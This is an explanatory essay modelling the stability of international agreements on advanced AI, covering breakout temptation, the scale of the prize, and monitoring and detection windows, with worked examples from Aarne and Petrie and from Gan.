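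B could avoid acting too late by attacking early, when the damage would also be smaller. For example, it could interfere with several training runs instead of bombing a data centre. But a small attack would probably cause only a short delay, so B might have to repeat it. If each year's sabotage carried a 5% risk of war, the chance of war within ten years would be about 40%. A would also learn from every attempt. It could spread its computers over more sites or hide them, making it harder for B to stop A and to know what A was doing.

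### Making an attack less necessary

Some researchers would rather reduce the need for such threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race unfolds, without relying on winning it or slowing it down.

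In the example, B has no reason to attack if it can keep the fall in its chance of winning below 8 points, even if A dictates the terms afterwards. Protecting missile submarines and military communications could help. B would not need to know exactly what A was building, or to persuade A that it was willing to risk a nuclear war. The main difficulty is that B would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

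However, a state can make the situation worse by protecting the wrong things. If B protects its ability to retaliate, A has less to gain from a breakout and B has less reason to fear one. But if A protects its data centres from attack, B loses a way of stopping A and might decide to attack before the protection is finished.

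## How the size of the prize affects the temptation to cheat

Even if AI would bring far more wealth and power than any earlier technology, states in a repeated game would not necessarily be more tempted to break an agreement to get it, because AI can also make the agreement worth more.

### When all the payoffs grow together

Suppose AI multiplies the yearly payoffs from cooperation, failure and dominance by the same number, k. The critical probability becomes

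q* = (kC − kN)/(kW − kN) = (C − N)/(W − N),

which is what it was before. A state now loses more if it cheats and fails, and that exactly offsets the larger reward for success. If D grows by the same factor, the discount factor needed for cooperation doesn't change either.

The critical probability does change if AI raises some payoffs more than others. The figures below are only illustrations, like the other calculations with the running example.

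| What AI changes | C | N | W | Critical probability (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.22 |
| All three payoffs grow tenfold | 30 | 10 | 100 | 0.22 |
| Only dominance grows tenfold | 3 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Dominance and cooperation grow tenfold | 30 | 1 | 100 | 0.29 |

If dominance becomes more valuable and nothing else changes, a 3% chance of achieving it is enough to break the agreement. If cooperation also becomes more valuable, and a failed attempt still leads to the old arms race, the agreement is safer than it was at the start.

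Which row applies depends partly on what the agreement allows. A permanent ban on advanced AI would leave C near its present level while W rose. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) compared a possible AI arms race with the nuclear one. They thought a ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk, because ordinary progress in AI offers large economic and humanitarian gains. They saw more promise in agreements that let development continue under stricter safety measures and share the benefits among all powers. Such an agreement would raise C along with W.

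A larger prize can still do harm when the ratio stays the same, because it can change q. A secret programme that costs 20 a year makes no sense when dominance is worth 10 a year, but it might when dominance is worth 100. Trager (2024) expects something similar in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*. AI researchers strongly prefer to share their results, but as the rewards become more apparent, states may have reasons to speed up and keep their work secret, as they did with nuclear weapons. More money and more secrecy would both make a breakout more likely to succeed.

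### Penalties that stay the same size

A fixed penalty for cheating deters less as the stakes grow. Suppose other countries respond to a failed attempt with sanctions that lower the cheater's payoff by 5 a year. N falls from 1 to −4, and the critical probability rises from 0.22 to 7/14, or 0.50.

Now let all the original payoffs grow tenfold while the sanctions still cost 5. Cooperation brings 30, dominance 100 and failure 10 − 5 = 5, so the critical probability is 25/95, or about 0.26. If the payoffs grow a hundredfold, it is 205/905, or about 0.23. With a fixed penalty F, the general formula is

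q* = [k(C − N) + F]/[k(W − N) + F].

As k grows, F matters less, and q* falls back towards 0.22. A state with a 30% chance of success would keep the agreement at the original stakes but break it once the stakes had grown more than fivefold.

A penalty that grows in proportion to the stakes keeps q* at 0.50. Shutting a violator out of the benefits of AI would probably be such a penalty, since the violator would lose more as the technology became more valuable. A fine or a trade embargo on ordinary goods would not grow with the stakes in this way.

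Shulman and Armstrong point out that a cheater that succeeds may escape the penalty, since a secret intelligence explosion might let it withstand any later sanctions. At a 30% chance of success, the expected penalty from sanctions in the example is 3.5 a year instead of 5, and at 90% it is only 0.5. Sanctions therefore deter cheating least when a breakout is most likely to work. In such cases, the chance that others detect the attempt early enough to stop it matters more.

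### Steady growth and sudden peaks

So far the payoffs have jumped to a new level and stayed there. If they keep growing, the expectation of growth can help an agreement. Suppose every payoff rises by a fraction g each year, whatever the states do. Cooperation is then worth

C + δ(1 + g)C + δ²(1 + g)²C + …,

so δ(1 + g) takes the place of δ. A state acts as if it were more patient because the later years contain more to lose.

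A state with a discount factor of 0.6 and a 10% chance of achieving dominance cheats if payoffs don't grow, because it needs a discount factor of about 0.65 to keep the agreement. If payoffs grow by 10% a year, its effective discount factor rises to 0.66, which is just enough to make cooperation worth more than cheating (about 8.8 in total, compared with about 8.7).

Growth can't save an agreement when q is above q*, for the same reason that patience can't. It also makes conflict more likely wherever patience does. In the earlier example, where an attempt brings a loss in the first year, a state fights if its discount factor is above about 0.74. A state with a discount factor of 0.70 stays at peace when payoffs are constant but fights when they grow by 10% a year.

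A temporary peak has a different effect from steady growth. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) studied firms that face fluctuating demand and keep prices high by threatening to retaliate against any firm that undercuts. They found that the temptation to undercut is often greater when demand is high. A firm that cuts its price in a boom wins more customers than it would at other times, but much of the punishment comes after demand has returned to normal, when the firm has less to lose.

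The same thing happens to states in the running example if all payoffs are ten times higher for one year and then return to normal. Cheating brings a state an extra 20 in that year. With no chance of dominance, the punishment reduces its payoff by 2 in each later year, a total of 18 at a discount factor of 0.9. The state therefore cheats, although it would have kept the agreement if payoffs had stayed ten times higher forever. A chance of permanent dominance lowers the largest peak the agreement can survive. If cheating in the peak year has a 10% chance of bringing dominance worth the normal 10 a year, even a fivefold peak is slightly too large.

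AI might create a temporary peak in the size of the prize if some of its benefits go only to whoever arrives first, for example in markets that nobody yet controls. The general increase in wealth that people expect from AI would not count as such a peak unless that wealth later disappeared.

Rotemberg and Saloner also show that firms can respond by lowering their prices during the boom, which reduces what any of them could gain by undercutting the others. States could similarly relax a limit when breaking it is most tempting. Suppose a looser limit in the peak year brings each state 25 instead of 30 and a cheater 40 instead of 50. The gain from cheating then falls from 20 to 15, which is less than the 18 the cheater would lose through punishment, so the agreement survives. This works against a short-lived temptation, but relaxing a limit on AI might also bring both states closer to a breakout.

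The evidence from industry is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found their theory consistent with the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little support for price wars in either booms or recessions. But it did find that prices were more likely to move against the business cycle in industries with high profit margins than in other industries, as the theory predicts.

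### Resources on a cosmic scale

Some writers think a civilisation with advanced AI could eventually use resources far beyond Earth. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 billion billion stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. If W includes all these stars, it is larger than anything states have fought over.

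The absolute size of such a prize still doesn't determine whether states will cheat. Suppose two states would share everything equally under an agreement, while a successful cheater would get everything and a failed one would get nothing. If each state values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much, then C is half of W and N is 0. The critical probability is 1/2 whether the states are dividing a province or most of the visible universe. With five equal states it would be 1/5, because each would get only a fifth of the total by sharing.

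A critical probability of 1/2 is higher than the 0.22 in the running example, but it offers little protection against cheating. If two evenly matched states raced for everything, each would have a 50% chance of winning, so a state with linear values would be indifferent between sharing and racing. Any head start from cheating would make racing the better choice, unless the race itself was costly or dangerous.

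The calculation also assumes that the agreement gives each state an equal share of space. If the agreement kept both states on Earth forever, C would be a tiny fraction of W, and a state with linear values would take almost any chance of dominance. Such a state would lose much less from an agreement that delayed expansion than from one that ruled it out.

However, distant stars should give most governments, which have elections or rivals to survive, very little additional reason to cheat. At an annual discount factor of 0.99, a payoff ten thousand years from now is worth about 10⁻⁴⁴ of the same payoff today, too little for even 6 billion billion stars to make a difference. In that time, a probe travelling at half the speed of light would cross only a small part of our own galaxy. Cosmic resources can still tempt a leader who hardly discounts the future, or who wants to own or shape as much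 of the universe as possible.

### Whether twice as much is worth twice as much

People usually value additional wealth less as they become richer. Someone with diminishing returns of this kind should prefer a secure half to an even chance of everything. The critical probability then depends on how much value the state places on half, on the whole and on what it keeps if it fails:

q* = [value of half − value of failure]/[value of everything − value of failure].

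The table shows the result if a failed cheater is left with one unit of resources. Under the square-root rule, having four times the resources is worth about twice as much. Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value.

| Total resources to divide | q* if value is linear | q* under the square-root rule | q* under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
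| 1,000 units | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 6 billion billion units | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

A vast prize thus supports restraint if its value to a state grows only logarithmically with its size. Half of the stars would then be worth almost as much as all of them, and a state would need to be at least 98% sure of success before it risked its share. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

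It is less clear that the people making the decision would have such preferences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that self-interested preferences usually reach diminishing returns quickly, while altruistic ones do so more slowly or not at all. As people become millions of times richer, they satisfy their self-interested preferences and spend more and more on whatever they value almost linearly. That need not be anything good, and Moorhouse and MacAskill mention someone who wants ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to himself.

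Whether these preferences affect a decision to cheat depends on what the cheater would lose. Suppose a leader values a comfortable life at 1 and owning everything at an additional 0.1, so that an equal split is worth 1.05 and dominance is worth 1.1. If failure would cost him both, q* is about 0.95. But if AI has made everyone so rich that he would live comfortably even after losing, failure is worth 1, and q* falls to 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. His slight preference for owning more now decides the matter because nothing else is at stake. Abundance therefore makes dominance less necessary, but it can also make a leader more willing to gamble on it.

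Moorhouse and MacAskill give some evidence that great wealth doesn't quickly make people more altruistic. By their estimate, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is consistent with the rich continuing to find ways to spend money on themselves, but it is weak evidence of whether they would risk half of what they have for the chance of twice as much.

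Some people may also care mainly about having more than their rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a cosmic competitor. If a state values being ahead at 1, equality at 0 and being behind at −1, and a failed attempt would leave it behind, the critical probability is 1/2 however much there is to divide.

An agreement can be worth more than half of the total to each side if the two sides want different things. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, most people want a pleasant civilisation that would fit into the Milky Way, while a small group wants to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. If the group takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. C is then almost as large as W, so the critical probability is close to 1. But they doubt that such bargains would be common among people with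 linear values, since each probably has a very particular idea of the best use for every resource. For example, two groups that want to build temples to different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that wants to protect nature.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a more hopeful example. Each person in a large population most wants simulations of themselves, which nobody else values. Everyone also values happy people in general, but only a thousandth as much. If a million people agree to spend everything on this shared goal, it gets a million times what one person could give alone. By each person's own standards, that outcome is a thousand times better than if everyone spent their share on simulations of themselves.

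The bargain changes the temptation to cheat less than this suggests. A person with a millionth of all resources would try to seize the rest if his chance of success were above one in a million, even if he would lose everything by failing. After the bargain, he would try only if his chance were above one in a thousand. Between two equal states, spending on a shared goal raises C only if each state values that goal more than half as much as its own.

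All of these examples concern individuals or groups with settled values, and a state is neither of these. Most citizens would probably gain little from owning a second galaxy, which suggests diminishing returns. But citizens may not make the decision, and a leader with an ideology to spread might value each additional piece of territory almost as much as the last. No government has had to choose between half of the universe and a gamble on the rest, so how a state would choose remains an open question.

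### A model of when an AI agreement is stable

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes an appendix on when two powers would keep an agreement that uses such guarantees. In this proposed technology, a processor attached to an AI chip makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. The value of dominance also determines most of the appendix's results.

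They give cooperation a value of 1 and express everything else relative to that. U(W) is the value of winning an AI race. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI or a destructive war. P(W | D) is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

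U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

The inequality is equivalent to requiring q, the probability that a defector achieves dominance, to be below the critical probability q*. A defector achieves dominance only if there is no catastrophe and it then wins the race, so q is (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D). With C at 1 and N at 0, q* is 1/U(W).

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The agreement is then stable if P(W | D) is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would defect only if it were roughly three times as likely to win as to lose. They think verification could plausibly detect a violation quickly enough to keep the odds below that level, since the chance of winning stays near 0.5 if the other side can respond at once.

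The 10% risk is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. They give weaker support for the value of 1.5, which they call a balance between two kinds of states. U(W) would be near 1 for states that are mostly content with what they have, and between 2 and 10 for states that value resources linearly, depending on the share those states could expect under the agreement.

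They acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to this choice. At U(W) = 2, which corresponds to two equal powers with linear values, the limit on P(W | D) falls from 0.74 to 0.56, so the agreement can hold only if defecting first brings little advantage. At U(W) = 10 the limit is 0.11, and the agreement fails even if defection brings no advantage.

Aarne and Petrie also state how large the risk of catastrophe must be for cooperation to be stable whatever the defector's chance of winning. They give this threshold as 1/U(W), but it does not follow from their inequality. The hardest case for the agreement is a defector that is certain to win if there is no catastrophe, so that P(W | D) is 1. The condition becomes

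U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1,

which rearranges to P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The two expressions agree only when U(W) is 2.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Highest stable P(W ∣ D) if P(doom) is 0.1 | Aarne and Petrie's stated risk threshold | Threshold implied by their inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

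The stated threshold makes the agreement look less secure than it is when the prize is modest and more secure than it is when the prize is large, which is the more dangerous error. If winning is worth 10 and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the stated rule implies that nobody would defect, but a state with more than a 12.5% chance of winning would. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 in the main example, which comes from the inequality itself.

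Another weakness is that the model treats defeat by a rival state as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that this makes defection more tempting. If defeat were worth half as much as cooperation, the limit in the main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.61.

The risk of catastrophe also depends on who is winning. The model implies that no lead could tempt a state to defect if the risk is high enough. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state far ahead could give up some of its lead to develop AI more carefully.

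*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) argues that developers will be very reckless if the most reckless one gains a large advantage, even if they all fear being wiped out much more than they value winning. This may be because recklessness can increase in small steps. Suppose ruin would be 20 times as bad as winning is good, and two equally careful developers each have a 50% chance of winning. If one could make itself almost certain to win by adding one percentage point to the risk of ruin, it would gain about half the value of winning and lose only a fifth of that value to the added risk. Its rival would have the same reason to match it, and both would then be back at even odds, with a higher risk of ruin. Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out this gradual escalation because any defection in it immediately starts a full race.

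How governments see the danger matters as much as its true size. Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that experiments showing how dangerous AI systems are would help governments cooperate. If the risk proved to be high, they would value reducing it together more, relative to getting ahead, than they had before.

A state that is already ahead may need more persuasion to join an agreement at all. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. With the values in their main example, it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) and cooperation only 1. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other side offered terms worth more than 1.08.

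## Whether detection can outpace a breakout

Aarne and Petrie's case for a stable AI agreement assumes that states would notice a violation soon enough to respond. A breakout is less likely to end in dominance if a rival discovers it early, so detection lowers q, the cheater's chance of success. In the running example, very patient rivals can keep their agreement if detection keeps q at or below 0.22, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation.

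### How much hidden cheating matters

Schelling and Halperin (1961), in *Strategy and arms control*, defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Enemies will always suspect each other of some cheating, so they need to know how much of it would change the military balance. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. He concluded from almost 40 years of experience that the only standard that works in practice is the ability to detect such violations in time to respond.

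How much a violation matters depends on how many weapons the agreement allows. Suppose each side may keep 1,000 missiles and one side hides another 50. The cheater then has 5% more than its rival, which is unlikely to decide a war. If each side may keep only 20 missiles, the same 50 hidden ones give the cheater 70 to its rival's 20. Deeper disarmament therefore needs closer inspection. Strategists call this relationship the Wiesner curve, after Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser.

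Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* used the same reasoning to choose a limit. Each side's force should be large enough that only a violation too big to hide could overwhelm it. Time added that tighter inspection would allow a lower limit. Abolishing nuclear weapons would be the most demanding case. The Stimson Center (2010) accepted that no country could at first be certain that the others had given up every weapon, but expected verification to build adequate confidence over time.

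A pause in AI development just short of superintelligence could also tolerate little cheating. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months might be decisive, a secret programme that gained a few months would matter as much as the 50 missiles hidden from a rival with 20. An agreement that stopped both countries much earlier could tolerate more cheating, because a cheater would be further from superintelligence.

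People also disagree about which violations matter. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, rejected the view that Soviet violations were irrelevant because they brought little advantage. It cited a new intercontinental missile and a missile-tracking radar as militarily significant. Krass observed that such arguments often conceal a disagreement about military doctrine. Someone who thinks a slight superiority is valuable will demand stricter verification than someone who thinks both sides already have more than enough weapons. Similarly, people who disagree about how large a lead in AI would be decisive will also disagree about how strict inspection has to be.

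### What happens after detection

Iklé (1961) argued in *After Detection – What?* that detection deters a state only if the state expects to suffer for what others find.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2018), an American defence research organisation, chose four historical cases of undisputed violations by states that dealt with their opponents for years. One is Germany's breach of the disarmament clauses in the Treaty of Versailles. The Allies knew about much of the German rearmament but did not stop it, and in 1935 Hitler openly renounced the clauses. Another is North Korea's nuclear programme. International inspectors found discrepancies in the country's nuclear declarations in 1992, and it tested its first bomb in 2006. Other countries had years to act in both cases, but they might have only months after an AI breakout.

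The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the last moment the rival can still keep it from succeeding. Detection takes up only part of that time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. Suppose a breakout takes 12 months. If inspectors need eight months to find it, the rival's government two months to decide what to do and its laboratories three months to restart work, the response comes a month late.

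### How much detection is enough

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement between two countries to pause their most advanced AI development. One is ahead of the other, and both pay in advance for monitoring. If either country secretly continues, monitors find evidence at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find something within a response window of w months is

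1 − e^(−mw).

At m = 0.1, for example, monitors take 10 months on average to find a secret programme and have a 70% chance of finding it within 12 months.

If the monitors find the programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and both end up in an open race. If they don't, the breakout succeeds. An open race is worth N to the cheater, a successful breakout W and cooperation C. Gan's payoffs are totals, not yearly amounts, so the model needs no discount factor and no separate first-year gain D. The chance q that a breakout succeeds is e^(−mw), and a country complies if this is no higher than the critical probability q*:

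e^(−mw) ≤ (C − N)/(W − N).

Taking logarithms gives the amount of monitoring that deterrence needs:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(W − N)/(C − N)].

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. Halving the response window doubles the rate at which monitors have to produce findings.

In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and expects to get half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and development costs 0.8. The payoffs are therefore

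- 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 for cooperation,
- 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for a successful breakout, and
- 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 for an open race.

The critical probability is (2.5 − 1)/(3.2 − 1) = 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68, and ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout, because a cheater gains 0.7 if the breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. With a 12-month window, monitors need to average only 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

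In the running example, the critical probability is only 0.22, so even very patient states need at least a 78% chance of detection. This requires about four times as much monitoring as in Gan's example.

A level of monitoring that deters a rational rival may offer little protection against one that cheats anyway. At Gan's threshold, a breakout would still have a 68% chance of success. A government unsure of how much its rival values dominance might want to keep that chance to 5%, which would require almost eight times as many findings a month.

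### What the two countries will pay for

Each country in the example pays 27m for monitoring. Before that expense, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so neither will accept a value of m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, monitors can deter a breakout only if the response window is at least

0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

If the window is shorter than this critical length, the countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter cheating, but they would do better by racing.

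The victim must also be willing to respond. It gets 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances and 1 from an open race, so it restarts. Under these payoffs, the answer to Iklé's question favours the agreement, though a real government might hesitate or decide that a race was too dangerous. Even when monitoring is affordable and the response is credible, both countries may race because each expects the other to.

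### Why the response window shrinks

The country that is behind, which Gan calls the follower, starts six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Much of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has less to absorb as it gets closer. Suppose its own research closes the capability gap by a fixed amount a each month, and it also absorbs a share δ of whatever gap G remains. The catch-up time is then

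(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

This version holds the follower's own research speed constant. In Gan's full calibration, that research speeds up, and the follower absorbs about 10.6% of the gap each month. Absorbed ideas account for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

During the pause both countries stop improving their models but continue to install computing power, which doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore begins with research four times as fast as if it had cheated on the first day. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, because extra computing power doesn't help it absorb the leader's ideas faster.

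| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9.

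Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change in that time. Gan contrasts this with Powell's shifts in power, because here the visible gap stays the same while the ability to break out grows. A fixed rule for inspectors can therefore become inadequate. If they had to find any violation within a year, they could take ten months to find a breakout that began at month 12 and still meet the standard, but the follower would have caught up after 8.6 months.

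### What would make the agreement last longer

The date of 18.9 months moves a long way when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
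| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never possible |
| The leader would gain 60% of control in an open race | 2.9 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement survives throughout the period the model can test. That period ends at month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, because after that a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months.

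Even these dates come well before the end of the five-year pause in Plan A, the proposed American–Chinese agreement that Gan uses as a motivating example. The window shrinks in the model because research capacity keeps growing. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding to that capacity, the window would stay at 12 months. But the chips used for research also serve ordinary customers, so both countries would have to give up commercial growth as well as more capable models.

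Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries would not pay for that much monitoring at the original cost, but they would at half the cost, at least at the start of the pause.

If the two are equal in capability as well, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. The response window then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If the cheater needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If it needs only six months' worth, cooperation is never possible at the original monitoring cost.

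### How much of Gan's result is assumed

Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and also chose the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The model derives the follower's shrinking window from these inputs but assumes that the leader's own breakout would take 12 months whenever it began. If the leader also benefits from growing computing power and needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to win, the last possible date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

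The game's chances of catastrophe are also assumptions, and they are lower than those in the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress. With the scenario's own risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart it, so the leader's threat to race isn't credible. With a much lower risk, a 25% chance that full-speed development causes a catastrophe, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. The finding that the window shrinks is therefore more reliable than any particular date.

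The model also counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader, which is far short of permanent dominance. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If success required reaching that milestone first, the follower's breakout would fail even without detection. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could exploit it before the leader recovered. Gan's example may therefore overstate the follower's chance of a permanent win, though the leader's own breakout could still be decisive.

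Finally, the model has no false alarms, but real inspectors can raise them. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argues that a verification system that gives more ambiguous evidence may still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

If inspections deter most cheating, most of the alarms they raise can be false. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm in 90% of cases where a state is cheating and 5% of cases where it isn't. If half of all states cheat, about 95% of alarms are genuine. But if the inspections deter so many states that only 2% cheat, only about 27% of alarms are genuine. A government that receives an alarm then has to decide whether to restart a dangerous race over an alarm that is probably false. If rivals expect it to wait for proof, the inspections will deter them less.

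### If the prize grows faster than the value of cooperation

Because of the logarithm in Gan's condition, monitoring doesn't have to increase as fast as the reward for cheating. The table multiplies W − N, the difference between a successful and a failed breakout, and keeps the gain from cooperating, C − N, at 1.5. The figures are illustrative, not results from Gan's paper.

| W − N | Detection chance needed | Monitoring needed, compared with Gan's example | Monitoring needed if 5% of secret programmes are undetectable |
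|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 32% | 1.0 times | 1.1 times |
| 22 | 93% | 7.0 times | 10.3 times |
| 220 | 99.3% | 13.0 times | no amount is enough |

The first tenfold increase is the hardest to match because it raises the required monitoring sevenfold, while the next less than doubles it. But the countries in Gan's example could not afford the monitoring needed to match even the first. The most they would pay for gives a 49% chance of detection within 12 months, far below the 93% they would need.

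If the gain from cooperating also grows tenfold, from 1.5 to 15, a 32% chance of detection is still enough. Both countries would be willing to pay ten times as much for monitoring. If inspections cost no more than before, the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 0.69 months. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier to verify if cooperation becomes more valuable too.

The limit is stricter if inspectors could never find some secret programmes. If a secret programme has a 5% chance of being undetectable, q can't fall below 0.05 however much the countries spend. Cooperation then fails whenever W − N is more than 20 times C − N. The ratio in the running example is 4.5, well within that limit. In Gan's example, a tenfold increase in W − N raises the ratio to about 15, so an agreement is still possible in principle, but a hundredfold increase raises it to about 147. Reducing the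 undetectable share to 1% would raise the limit only to 100.

### How ready AI verification is

The most useful figure for judging a real AI agreement would be m, the rate at which monitors would find a secret programme. There is no public record of rivals inspecting each other's AI development under a treaty, so any value for m is a guess.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that arms control isn't prepared for AI. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Experts developed a detector that could do this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that there is no comparable way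 to detect a dangerous outcome from AI before it occurs. Researchers are trying to understand how AI models work internally, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

This objection applies most strongly to an agreement about what an AI system may do. A pause in development is simpler to verify, because inspectors only have to determine whether a country is training more capable models. In Plan A, countries would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs could take place only at audited sites. Chips and buildings are physical, so these inspections would more closely resemble nuclear ones. But Gan treats whether such measures would work technically as a separate problem that the model does not solve.

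Counting chips would also not measure software improvements, so inspectors would have to revise their estimates of what a given number of chips could do. Gan reports that Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification and AI treaties stresses both quick detection and updating the rules as the technology changes. Fujimoto and Benz point out that negotiations are slow and that AI may advance considerably before they end. They also note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons.

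Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control, and that countries could begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other more about military AI research. These measures could make later inspection easier but would not by themselves reveal a secret breakout. Even the nuclear precedent weakened when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

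### Whether AI helps inspectors more than cheaters

AI could also change how easy it is to hide a forbidden programme. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) compare the ability to pursue a secret nuclear weapons programme with the ability to detect one. They assume initial scores of 50 for detection and 20 for concealment, because experts generally think detection currently has the advantage. They don't offer these scores as a forecast.

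The main worry is that the ability to break out and the ability to detect a breakout will grow at different speeds. Commercial demand improves general-purpose AI continuously, whatever effect that has on weapons programmes. Detection depends on governments and international bodies, which have tended to improve it in bursts after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after the discovery in 1991 that they had largely missed an extensive secret nuclear programme in Iraq.

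AI can also help inspectors search satellite images for suspicious sites, find unusual patterns in trade records and distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes. Allison and Herzog discuss Montgomery's more hopeful suggestion that states may struggle to use new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they often have in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI may spread more easily because many countries already have people who know how to use it.

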